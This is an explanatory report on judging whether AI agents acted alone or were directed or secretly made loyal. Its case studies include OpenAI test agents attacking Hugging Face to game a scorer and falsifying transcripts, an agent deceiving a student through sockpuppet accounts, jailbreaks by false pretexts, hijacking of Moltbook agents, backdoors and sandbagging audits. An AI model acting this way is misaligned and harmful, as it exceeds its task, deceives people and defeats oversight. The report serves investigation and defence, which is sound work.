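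AI companies also have a commercial interest in publishing these reports. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. A report that spies rely on Claude also advertises Claude's capabilities, and Anthropic used the GTG-1002 report to argue that defenders need such models too. The September report includes accusations against seven Chinese AI laboratories that compete with Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the report's reassuring finding that, apart from one case of copying by a competitor, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

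LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had released open models and strict rules on them would have hurt it. Motive is also a poor test of whether a statement is true. Anthropic published many details that reflected badly on it, such as Claude inventing results and a Chinese police academy student getting round a refusal by asking again. It had little to gain by making these up. Its incentives are more likely to affect which cases it publishes and how dramatically it describes the AI's part in them.

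Anthropic's record is a reason to be careful with its claims about what its models can do. According to The Stack, its security chief said in 2024 that a Claude model could find complex software flaws, but a researcher pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix in the chief's example. By 2026 hackers were using Claude to find real, previously unknown flaws, so the 2024 claim was premature.

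Different parts of the GTG-1002 story therefore deserve different grades. B2 would be fair for Anthropic's claim that hackers used Claude, since the company held the records and had to admit that its safeguards had failed. Its attribution to the Chinese state might rate C3, because Anthropic relied on evidence from outside its own service and published little of it. Neither grade supports a claim that Claude was secretly cooperating with the hackers. By Anthropic's account, the hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless, which they would hardly have needed to do with a willing partner.

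## Whether humans directed the AI or it acted alone

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved the attacks. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack, and the company assumed in its first account that someone had told them to. People have also made the opposite mistake, treating posts that humans had prompted as the independent behaviour of machines.

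### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its network over a weekend. The company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this allowed it to build a timeline, identify which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The agents seemed to be running on software made for security research.

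Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the agents. It suggested that it might be either a commercial model that someone had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an open-weight model without such rules. In both cases, it assumed an attacker had set the agents to work, as the industry had been forecasting. It did not consider the true explanation, which was that a laboratory's own test had gone wrong. Leaving out an explanation amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can then raise it. Investigators can guard against this by reserving some probability for explanations they have not thought of.

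OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff traced an alert about odd activity in its research systems to a hacking test OpenAI was running on its own models. They saw no connection with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

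These matches differ in strength. Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, so two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. The server name connected OpenAI's systems to the attack, but OpenAI could have been another victim whose machines the attacker was using. The appearance of the same storage account in both investigations is much harder to explain as coincidence.

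OpenAI could then check its own records, which Hugging Face could not see. They showed that an unreleased research model had done most of the work and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sold to the public, had played a smaller part. Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs whether the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task, but OpenAI's records also contained the agents' instructions and written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues, who examined many of these records for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

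A company's denial is weak evidence until it has searched its logs for the particular incident. OpenAI had held some of the relevant records for weeks without understanding them. On 27 June an alert had led its staff to agents using an improvised message board during the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. If a reporter had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, an honest employee might well have said no.

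Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of the board's assignments while it was active. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, vetoing a plan and telling others to stop. An outsider who saw this division of labour could reasonably have inferred that a criminal gang with a leader was behind it. The details are somewhat uncertain because agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts and the investigators depended on data from OpenAI.

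Activity on the message board peaked on Saturday 11 July, probably because OpenAI had launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The timing could also have misled an outsider, because hackers often strike at weekends, when fewer staff are on duty.

What the intruders took was a better clue. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and the data they took included private files from a cybersecurity benchmark. Those files would have been hard to sell but obviously useful to anyone taking such a test. A rival laboratory might also have wanted them for cheating on the benchmark, so the clue would have narrowed the list of suspects without identifying the intruders.

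Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the attack, so people did not direct it under the effective-control test. But OpenAI's staff had set the agents the goal of solving hacking exercises, turned off some of their safeguards, and trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Although the agents chose the target themselves, saying that they "acted alone" is misleading because it leaves out these earlier human decisions.

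Outsiders have had less success identifying who runs the agents when no company comes forward. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then searched the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases and found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could read the posts but, for most of the sites, could not tell who was running the agents. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Shared phrases also become weaker evidence once a report publishes them, because anyone can copy them.

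### False identities in a British test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises by seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action on the live internet that AISI had not approved. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent, so there were fewer separate incidents than the total suggests. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

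In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to an open-source project. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, posted a public warning. The agent replied from two accounts. The one that had offered the code, miraholt31, insisted that it was harmless, and the other, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, agreed. Demir began to doubt himself but held firm, and the project's owner rejected the code. Demir told Reuters (2026) that he had taken his opponent for a human "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned that it was an AI only when AISI contacted him.

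Demir's inference would have been sound a few years earlier. Now that AI agents also lie to achieve their goals, a lie is much weaker evidence that a person is involved.

Two accounts that agree are also weak evidence of two people. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

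The agent certainly contacted real people, and it emailed some of them uninvited. Ordinary use by a gang doesn't easily explain why an AI would start conversations, but an agent acting alone explains it well.

Whether the agent meant to deceive anyone depends partly on whether it thought the people it dealt with were real. It chose the project because it wrongly believed the developer was connected to its exercise. Its written reasoning sometimes treated the setting as the real world and sometimes as part of the test, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). If it took Demir for a character in the exercise, it may not have intended to deceive a real person. But its false identities misled him either way, and an investigator can establish that without deciding what the agent believed.

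A recruit agrees to take part in a plan while knowing roughly what it is. This agent hid its plan from the people it wrote to. If the project's owner had accepted the code, the owner would have been deceived into helping, like GOLD OGRE's AI agents, which did the gang's work because the gang had lied to them about it. An email from an AI agent in a gang member's inbox would therefore prove only contact. To show recruitment, an investigator would also need to find that the agent had disclosed its plan and that the gang member had agreed to help.

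The closest thing to recruitment was among the AI agents. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task it had set them, and it reported no sign of a human group behind them.

AISI also found that a faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to believe that they could not solve the exercise within its rules. That may have pushed them towards more extreme methods, but it does not explain all of the misbehaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions.

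### People behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and started inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

The forum had no reliable way to keep people out. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 humans were behind its 1.5 million agents and that the forum had no check to distinguish an AI from a simple script, according to Fortune (2026). The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. In February the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation, examined about 47,000 posts from the forum's first three days and warned that the line between human and AI authorship was "fundamentally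 ambiguous".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones. Agents on the forum normally woke on a schedule, every four hours or more, to read and post. A person who tells an agent to post right away disrupts that schedule. Li measured the disruption with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. For example, gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours average 4 hours and give a coefficient of about 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours also average 4 hours but give a coefficient of 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

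Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six famous themes, such as the religion and the hostility to humans. None was clearly autonomous, but this is less decisive than it sounds, because only three of the six had irregular timing. One was mixed, and Li could not classify the other two by timing.

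The percentages are uncertain too. Li had no posts with known authors to test the method on, and had to leave out the 82 per cent of agents that posted fewer than five times. The main check relied on a shutdown in early February, after which agents had to log in again. Li reports in one passage that the human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that the autonomous ones did.

A larger difficulty is that timing detects only one kind of human influence. An owner can write a hostile personality into an agent's settings and then leave it to post on schedule. Li's measure would classify that agent as autonomous, although a person chose its personality. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, thought this had happened with the forum's most prolific manipulators, agents with names such as "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan". One of the researchers says in Simula's *New security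 risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that these agents "were instructed to have this behaviour".

Large bursts of activity were just as ambiguous. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of the forum, documents coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. One person with a script can do this, though it might look like AI systems acting together on their own. Li found four accounts that had written about a third of the comments in an early sample, often within seconds of each other on the same post, and attributed them to a single operator. Even that attribution is open to doubt, because the comments were more varied than Li expected from one operator.

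Agents may also follow people other than their owners. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how security researchers used content on the forum to make more than 1,000 agents in over 70 countries respond to them within a week. The researchers asked for nothing harmful, but a malicious group could have used the same method to cause harm and left a trail that led to the agents' innocent owners.

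Some agents on Moltbook probably posted without anyone prompting them. But people could easily prompt the dramatic posts, and seem to have prompted many of them, so a hostile or conspiratorial post from an AI account is weak evidence of what the AI would do unprompted.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and a 1,100-word attack on him appeared on the agent's blog. He examined the agent's public activity and reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and that the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch.

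Software was almost certainly doing the work, because nobody types for 59 hours. But as Shambaugh recognised, someone could still have told the agent at the start to hit back at critics. The timing does little to settle that question, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are three possible explanations, each with a starting probability of one third: the agent acted alone, its operator ordered the attack, or a human was posing as an agent. Suppose also that an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity has an 80 per cent chance of occurring under either of the first two and a 2 per cent chance under the third. Observing that stretch lowers the probability of the third explanation to about 1 per cent and raises the other two to about 49 per cent each, leaving those two equally likely.

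The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and claimed to have sent it only short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it appeared.

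The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down." The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. If the operator wrote them, that was careless because they made a fight more likely, but it was not the same as ordering one.

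On The Shamblog, Shambaugh gave a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human had written it while posing as an AI. Those odds are reasonable because the post contained obviously invented facts and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written it by hand. The agent also later apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would have had little reason to arrange.

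The operator's admission to running the agent is easy to believe because it invited blame, but the denial of having ordered the attack deserves less trust because it reduced that blame. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. The best evidence would be the messages the operator sent in the hours before the post appeared. Those would be hard to assemble because the operator had switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

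### Signs of human direction

Some kinds of evidence can help to show whether a person ordered an AI's act, though each has its own way of misleading.

| Evidence | Suggests human direction when | Can mislead when |
|---|---|---|
| Account ownership | Only the owner could give the agent instructions | Someone has stolen the account, or is steering the agent through text it reads |
| Prompts | They name the target or the act, and someone sent them beforehand | They set only a general aim |
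| Payment | Someone pays for a particular attack | The money covers only the agent's general running costs |
| Timing | The agent stops before risky steps and continues after a person replies | A schedule or a batch of tests produces a similar pattern |
| Who benefits | Only one party could use what the act produced | Someone finds a way to profit afterwards |

Prompts are the most useful of these because they can show the decision itself. If OpenAI's records had contained an instruction to break into Hugging Face, this would have been a case of human direction, even if the agents did other things on their own. The lack of such an instruction is much weaker evidence that the agents acted alone if the records are incomplete, as they would be for an agent that had used several companies' models.

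Records of who owned and paid for an account usually identify someone who can answer questions. They rarely show what that person intended, because MJ Rathbun's operator and a gang ordering an attack would both have needed an account and a way to pay for it.

Inferring who directed an AI from who benefited requires particular care. An hour or two after Shambaugh's story began to spread, someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent. Anyone planning to profit from it would have had a motive to stage the attack. Shambaugh thought it more likely that unconnected opportunists had seen a chance to make money, with good reason, because nobody could have known in advance that the story would become popular.

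Speed, scale and sophistication are much weaker evidence for telling the two explanations apart. Speed can show that a machine carried out the steps, but a person may have started the machine. If a gang had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the log could still have contained 17,000 rapid actions. Scale is also weak evidence, because one person can run hundreds of Moltbook accounts, and 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack without anyone assigning them to it. Sophistication used to suggest skilled human planning, but the OpenAI agents discovered and used previously unknown software flaws on their own. When an investigator already knows that a capable AI took part, all three have likelihood ratios close to 1 on the question of whether anyone told it to.

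### Responding before the answer is known

Officials may have to act before they have any of this evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times in 2025 to test how they might do so. Players acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. The players learned only in the second half, set about a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

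The players' preferred responses depended heavily on the culprit. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition against them. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help even more urgently, to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so a mistaken attribution could have alienated the partner it needed most.

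The players therefore also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted a faster way to trace an AI agent to its owner and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

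The exercise is better evidence of what such a group would want to know than of which response would work. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials, and each session lasted two hours. The scenario also guaranteed them an answer after a week. Hugging Face had its answer four days after announcing the break-in, but only because OpenAI recognised its own agents' work and got in touch, which a gang or a hostile state would have had good reason not to do.

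## Whether the AI has been made to serve the group

If someone had trained an AI to serve a group, the group would not need to give it orders. The prompts and payment records could then look ordinary, so investigators would have to test the AI itself.

### Loyalty, backdoor, hijacking and bias

People who call an AI "compromised" may mean that it has a secret loyalty, a backdoor or an unplanned bias, or that outsiders have hijacked it. These problems have different causes and would lead to different behaviour.

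In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use "principal" to mean the actor that a secretly loyal model serves. The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. A shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's products under a published policy is biased, but it has no secret loyalty.

Whoever plants a fixed-trigger backdoor chooses in advance what kind of input will trigger it and what the model will then do. In a Microsoft demonstration, for example, an agent ran an attacker's command after a change of date. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* contrasts this with a model that has a general goal of advancing someone's interests and works out for itself how to do so. Such a model needs some internal representation of who its principal is and what the principal wants, which a fixed-trigger backdoor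 does not require.

Hijacking can happen to a sound model, because the fault is in the access controls around it. An unplanned bias is an unintended fault in the model itself, such as a tendency to give worse help to people from a particular place.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | The AI favours its principal in many kinds of task, and its conduct changes when the principal's interests change | It passes up easy chances to help the principal |
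| Fixed-trigger backdoor | The same act follows whenever the trigger appears | The act varies sensibly with the circumstances |
| Hijacking | The misconduct begins when an outsider gains access and ends when the outsider loses it | A clean copy with no outside input does the same thing |
| Unplanned bias | Uneven treatment follows a name or topic, even where it helps nobody | The treatment follows one actor's interests when the names change |

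Hijacking is usually the easiest of these to check. If a clean copy of the model makes the same mistake when given the same task on an isolated computer, an intruder in the original system is unlikely to have caused it. Anyone can run this check on an open-weight model, but checking a closed one requires the developer's help.

The prior probability of deliberate tampering also depends on which group is accused. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates the technical ability of hostile states as very high and that of insiders at AI companies as high, whereas terrorists have moderate ability and serious shortages of money and expertise. A claim that an extremist group has secretly trained a leading commercial model therefore needs more evidence than the same claim about a state. A gang could more easily retrain its own copy of an open-weight model, but that would not affect the copies other people use.

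### How broad a loyalty is

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two scales that Kwon and colleagues use to describe secret loyalties. Activation breadth ranges from a model that acts only on a narrow, preselected trigger to one that continually judges whether the moment is right. Action space breadth ranges from one fixed action to anything the model thinks would help. The invented examples below show the four extremes.

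| | One set act | Whatever would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | On a certain date, the model sends a file to the gang | After hearing a code word, the model works for the gang in any way it can |
| **Always active** | Whenever anyone asks for a supplier, the model recommends the gang's front company | In every task, the model looks for a way to help the gang |

On this scheme, a backdoor that performs one act for a particular actor is the narrowest kind of secret loyalty. Most people imagine the model in the bottom right-hand corner when they hear that an AI is secretly working for someone. Researchers have trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models, but in 2026 it was still unclear whether existing methods could produce the broadest kind. Evidence of a single-act backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model is working for a group more generally.

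The two scales also affect what a test can find. A model that favours its principal in every task gives investigators many chances to notice. A model that does so only on a rare trigger may pass a thousand tests because the trigger never came up, so the likelihood ratio of those results is close to 1.

### The matched-control test

A matched control is a comparison case that differs only in what is being tested. To test whether an AI is loyal to a group, investigators keep the task the same and change only who would gain or lose from the answer.

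1. Before running anything, the investigators write down which beneficiary they suspect, which tasks they will use and what will count as a flaw.
2. They write each task in two versions that differ only in whom the work is for. One names a target of the suspected group, and the other names a similar organisation in which the group has no interest.
3. They give each version to a fresh instance with the same settings, in random order.
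4. They remove the names from the answers and pass them to graders who do not know which version produced which answer.
5. They compare the rate of flaws in the two sets and allow for the number of comparisons they have made.

The fourth step is easy to neglect, but a grader who expects sabotage will look harder at the answers written for the group's targets and find more wrong with them.

Suppose officials suspect that a coding model secretly serves a ransomware gang that attacks private clinics. The numbers here are invented. Investigators write two versions of each of 500 tasks, one for a clinic on the gang's target list and one for a similar clinic that the gang has ignored. Graders find serious flaws in 60 of the 500 answers for target clinics (12 per cent) and 20 of the 500 for ignored clinics (4 per cent).

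The usual way to judge such a gap is to divide it by its standard error, the amount by which it would typically vary through chance alone. The result is called z. Across both sets, 80 of 1,000 answers were flawed, a rate of 0.08, so:

z = (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ √(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.08 ÷ 0.0172 ≈ 4.7

If the clinic's name made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in a million. This assumes 500 separate tasks. Fifty tasks run ten times each would be weaker evidence, because a quirk in one task could cause ten of the flaws.

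The investigators may have had no particular group in mind. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that only a limited number of actors could plausibly have a model trained to serve them, so investigators can list the candidates and test each one. But the more candidates they test, the more likely they are to find a large gap by chance. With 40 candidates and the common 5 per cent false-alarm threshold for each test, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent, if the tests are independent.

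The simplest remedy, known as the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the chance of error by the number of tests. This raises three in a million to roughly one in 8,000, so the result for the clinics easily remains significant. If the graders had found 35 flawed answers for the gang's targets instead of 60, z would have been about 2.1. That would look convincing in a single test, but investigators who tried 40 candidates should expect one or two such results from a model with no bias.

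### What a positive result leaves open

The clinic result would be strong evidence that something about the targets' names affects the code, but it would not identify who caused this. The developer, a single employee, or an outsider who tampered with the training material might have done it. Or perhaps nobody did. The gang may prefer clinics with a reputation for poor security, and the model may have learned to associate those clinics' names with bad code. In that case, the controls were not as well matched as the investigators thought.

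The result also would not identify who benefits, because badly written software at a clinic helps every gang that might attack it. Investigators could narrow this down by keeping the names but reversing the group's interests, for example by telling the model that the gang now relies on the clinic's software to collect its money. A model loyal to the gang should then write better code, while one that is merely averse to the clinic's name should keep writing bad code. A backdoor with the name as its fixed trigger would probably also produce bad code, so this test cannot distinguish a backdoor from an accidental aversion.

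Evidence of intent has to come mainly from people and their records, because neither a z of 4.7 nor a z of 10 shows intent. Investigators would want to know who had access to the training data, whether anyone added material about the clinics, and what staff wrote to one another about it.

### DeepSeek's code and Chinese politics

The anonymous American official who accused DeepSeek of helping China's army was describing the company, but the security company CrowdStrike tested one of its models, DeepSeek-R1, using something close to a matched-control design. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 descriptions of the customer, ranging from "based in the USA" to "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. The researchers sent every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts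 in total. They ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the answers.

The model's code had serious vulnerabilities 19 per cent of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is closer to 43 per cent, or about eight percentage points. The company also reported significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom China's government has persecuted.

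The Tibet figure is less impressive after a correction for the number of comparisons. Each description produced 250 answers, so the gap between 19 and 27.2 per cent gives a z-score of about 2.2. With 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, a Bonferroni correction would require about 3.5. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. However, the three subjects it names are all sensitive to China's government, and chance is less likely to explain that pattern than a single high number. A better test would pool all the answers about Tibet, whatever the type of customer, and compare them with all those about places that are not sensitive.

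The grading leaves some doubt too. Another AI model scored the code, and in a sample of 85 answers it agreed with a human 91 per cent of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. That is accurate enough to detect a sizeable difference, provided the mistakes fall evenly on both sides of the comparison. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the customer's identity from the grader. Even if it did, code written for a Tibetan bank may well contain the word "Tibet", which could bias the scores.

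In CrowdStrike's most striking example, the model wrote a website for Uyghurs that never checked who was logging in, and anyone could open the page for managing user accounts. The researchers repeated the request several times and found serious flaws each time. A website for football fans had milder flaws, but it is only a rough control because the two requests differed in more than the customer's identity.

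The evidence on refusals is much stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. In some cases, its written reasoning included a full plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. But this is ordinary censorship, and a poor way to serve Beijing covertly, because customers can see the refusals and go elsewhere.

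CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to comply had taught it to associate certain names with bad things. This association might then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour in other areas. CrowdStrike acknowledged that it did not have enough information to determine the cause.

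CrowdStrike found that the code was worse still when the request named the Islamic State as the customer, according to The Washington Post's September 2025 report on the research. China's government opposes the Islamic State, but so does almost everyone else. The result therefore fits a general tendency to do poor work for people the model associates with harm, and loyalty to Beijing is not needed to explain it. Investigators could also ask for software that Chinese police would use in Tibet. A model loyal to the Chinese state should write that code carefully, but the code should still be poor if the model is reacting badly to the word "Tibet".

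The study is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treated some customers differently and moderate evidence that it wrote worse code for some of them. It is weak evidence of a secret loyalty, because an unplanned bias would explain the same results about as well. A business in Tibet would still be wise to use another model.

### Grok and Elon Musk

*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek's model with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, days after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel".

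Grok's consulting Musk's opinions looks like a model serving a principal, and Kwon and colleagues cite the case when arguing that secret loyalties deserve attention. But Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in xAI's standing rules for Grok. He guessed that Grok had inferred whose opinion mattered from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI.

xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. According to the company, when someone asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI called this undesirable and changed Grok's rules, telling it to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

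xAI had an interest in calling the behaviour accidental, and would probably have done so even if someone had arranged it. But other evidence supports its account. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok compared the arguments at length instead of looking up Musk's views. This was a small controlled test, since only the request for a personal opinion changed, and the result fits xAI's explanation. A model made to promote Musk's views should have promoted them in both answers. One pair of questions is weak evidence, though, because Grok's behaviour varied even when the wording was identical. When another user asked the original question, Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

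Grok also displayed its searches to anyone who opened its reasoning, which is how users discovered them. The favouritism was therefore not hidden, although xAI had not announced it. The most likely explanation is an unplanned bias towards the company's owner. Such a bias could still matter a great deal if millions of people rely on the answers.

### How well auditors find hidden behaviour

Users discovered Grok's behaviour because it was visible. Researchers test how well auditors can find something hidden in a model by giving them models with a secret that the researchers know but don't reveal.

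Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although four teams and one model are too few to measure how much.

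The experiment included no innocent model, so it could not show how often auditors wrongly accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. One team at Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests. The other three were innocent but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

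The auditors got one model right out of five. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. In this tiny sample, an accusation had a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.5, so it was slight evidence of innocence. After a further 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, the auditors still got only two out of five right. The designers had set out to fool them, and an ordinary model would not have habits chosen to look suspicious. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of treating strange behaviour as a sign of a secret purpose.

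Larger tests use AI auditors, which can repeat an investigation many times. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The best additional tool, which used another AI to produce a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58 per cent.

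Even the better figure allows the agent ten guesses, most of which must have been wrong, so an investigator who published all ten as findings would make many false accusations for each correct one. The benchmark also included no models without a planted behaviour, so it cannot measure how often the agent would have reported a secret loyalty to Russia in a model that had none.

Knowing which groups to compare can make favouritism easier to detect. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, but the agent seldom noticed this in ordinary conversation. One of the tools produced sample messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to run a matched-control test of how the model treated staff from different laboratories. It then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of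 the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Having evidence was often not enough. In another case, summaries of a model's conversations directly described its growing cheerfulness, but the agent mistook this for flattery. People can misread evidence in the same way, especially if they expect a particular answer.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that questioning a model rarely exposes a narrow loyalty, though auditors do somewhat better when they already suspect the right person or group. If auditors only talked to the model and found nothing, their report should therefore do very little to lower the estimated probability of a secret loyalty. It should count for more if they also examined the model's weights and training data.

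Auditors can also look for sabotage in records of what an AI has done. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors reviewed complete records of research projects and struggled to tell which projects a researcher had sabotaged.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea and named TraderTraitor, a hacking group it had already blamed for a $1.5 billion theft in 2025. Two companies that trace cryptocurrency, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had pointed to the same group within a day of the theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

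The day after the Binance theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous'* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI involvement. Within four days, on 3 November, Binance disclosed that the attackers had used one of its internal AI tools. The article fairly described what people knew at the time, but it was not a finding that AI had played no part.

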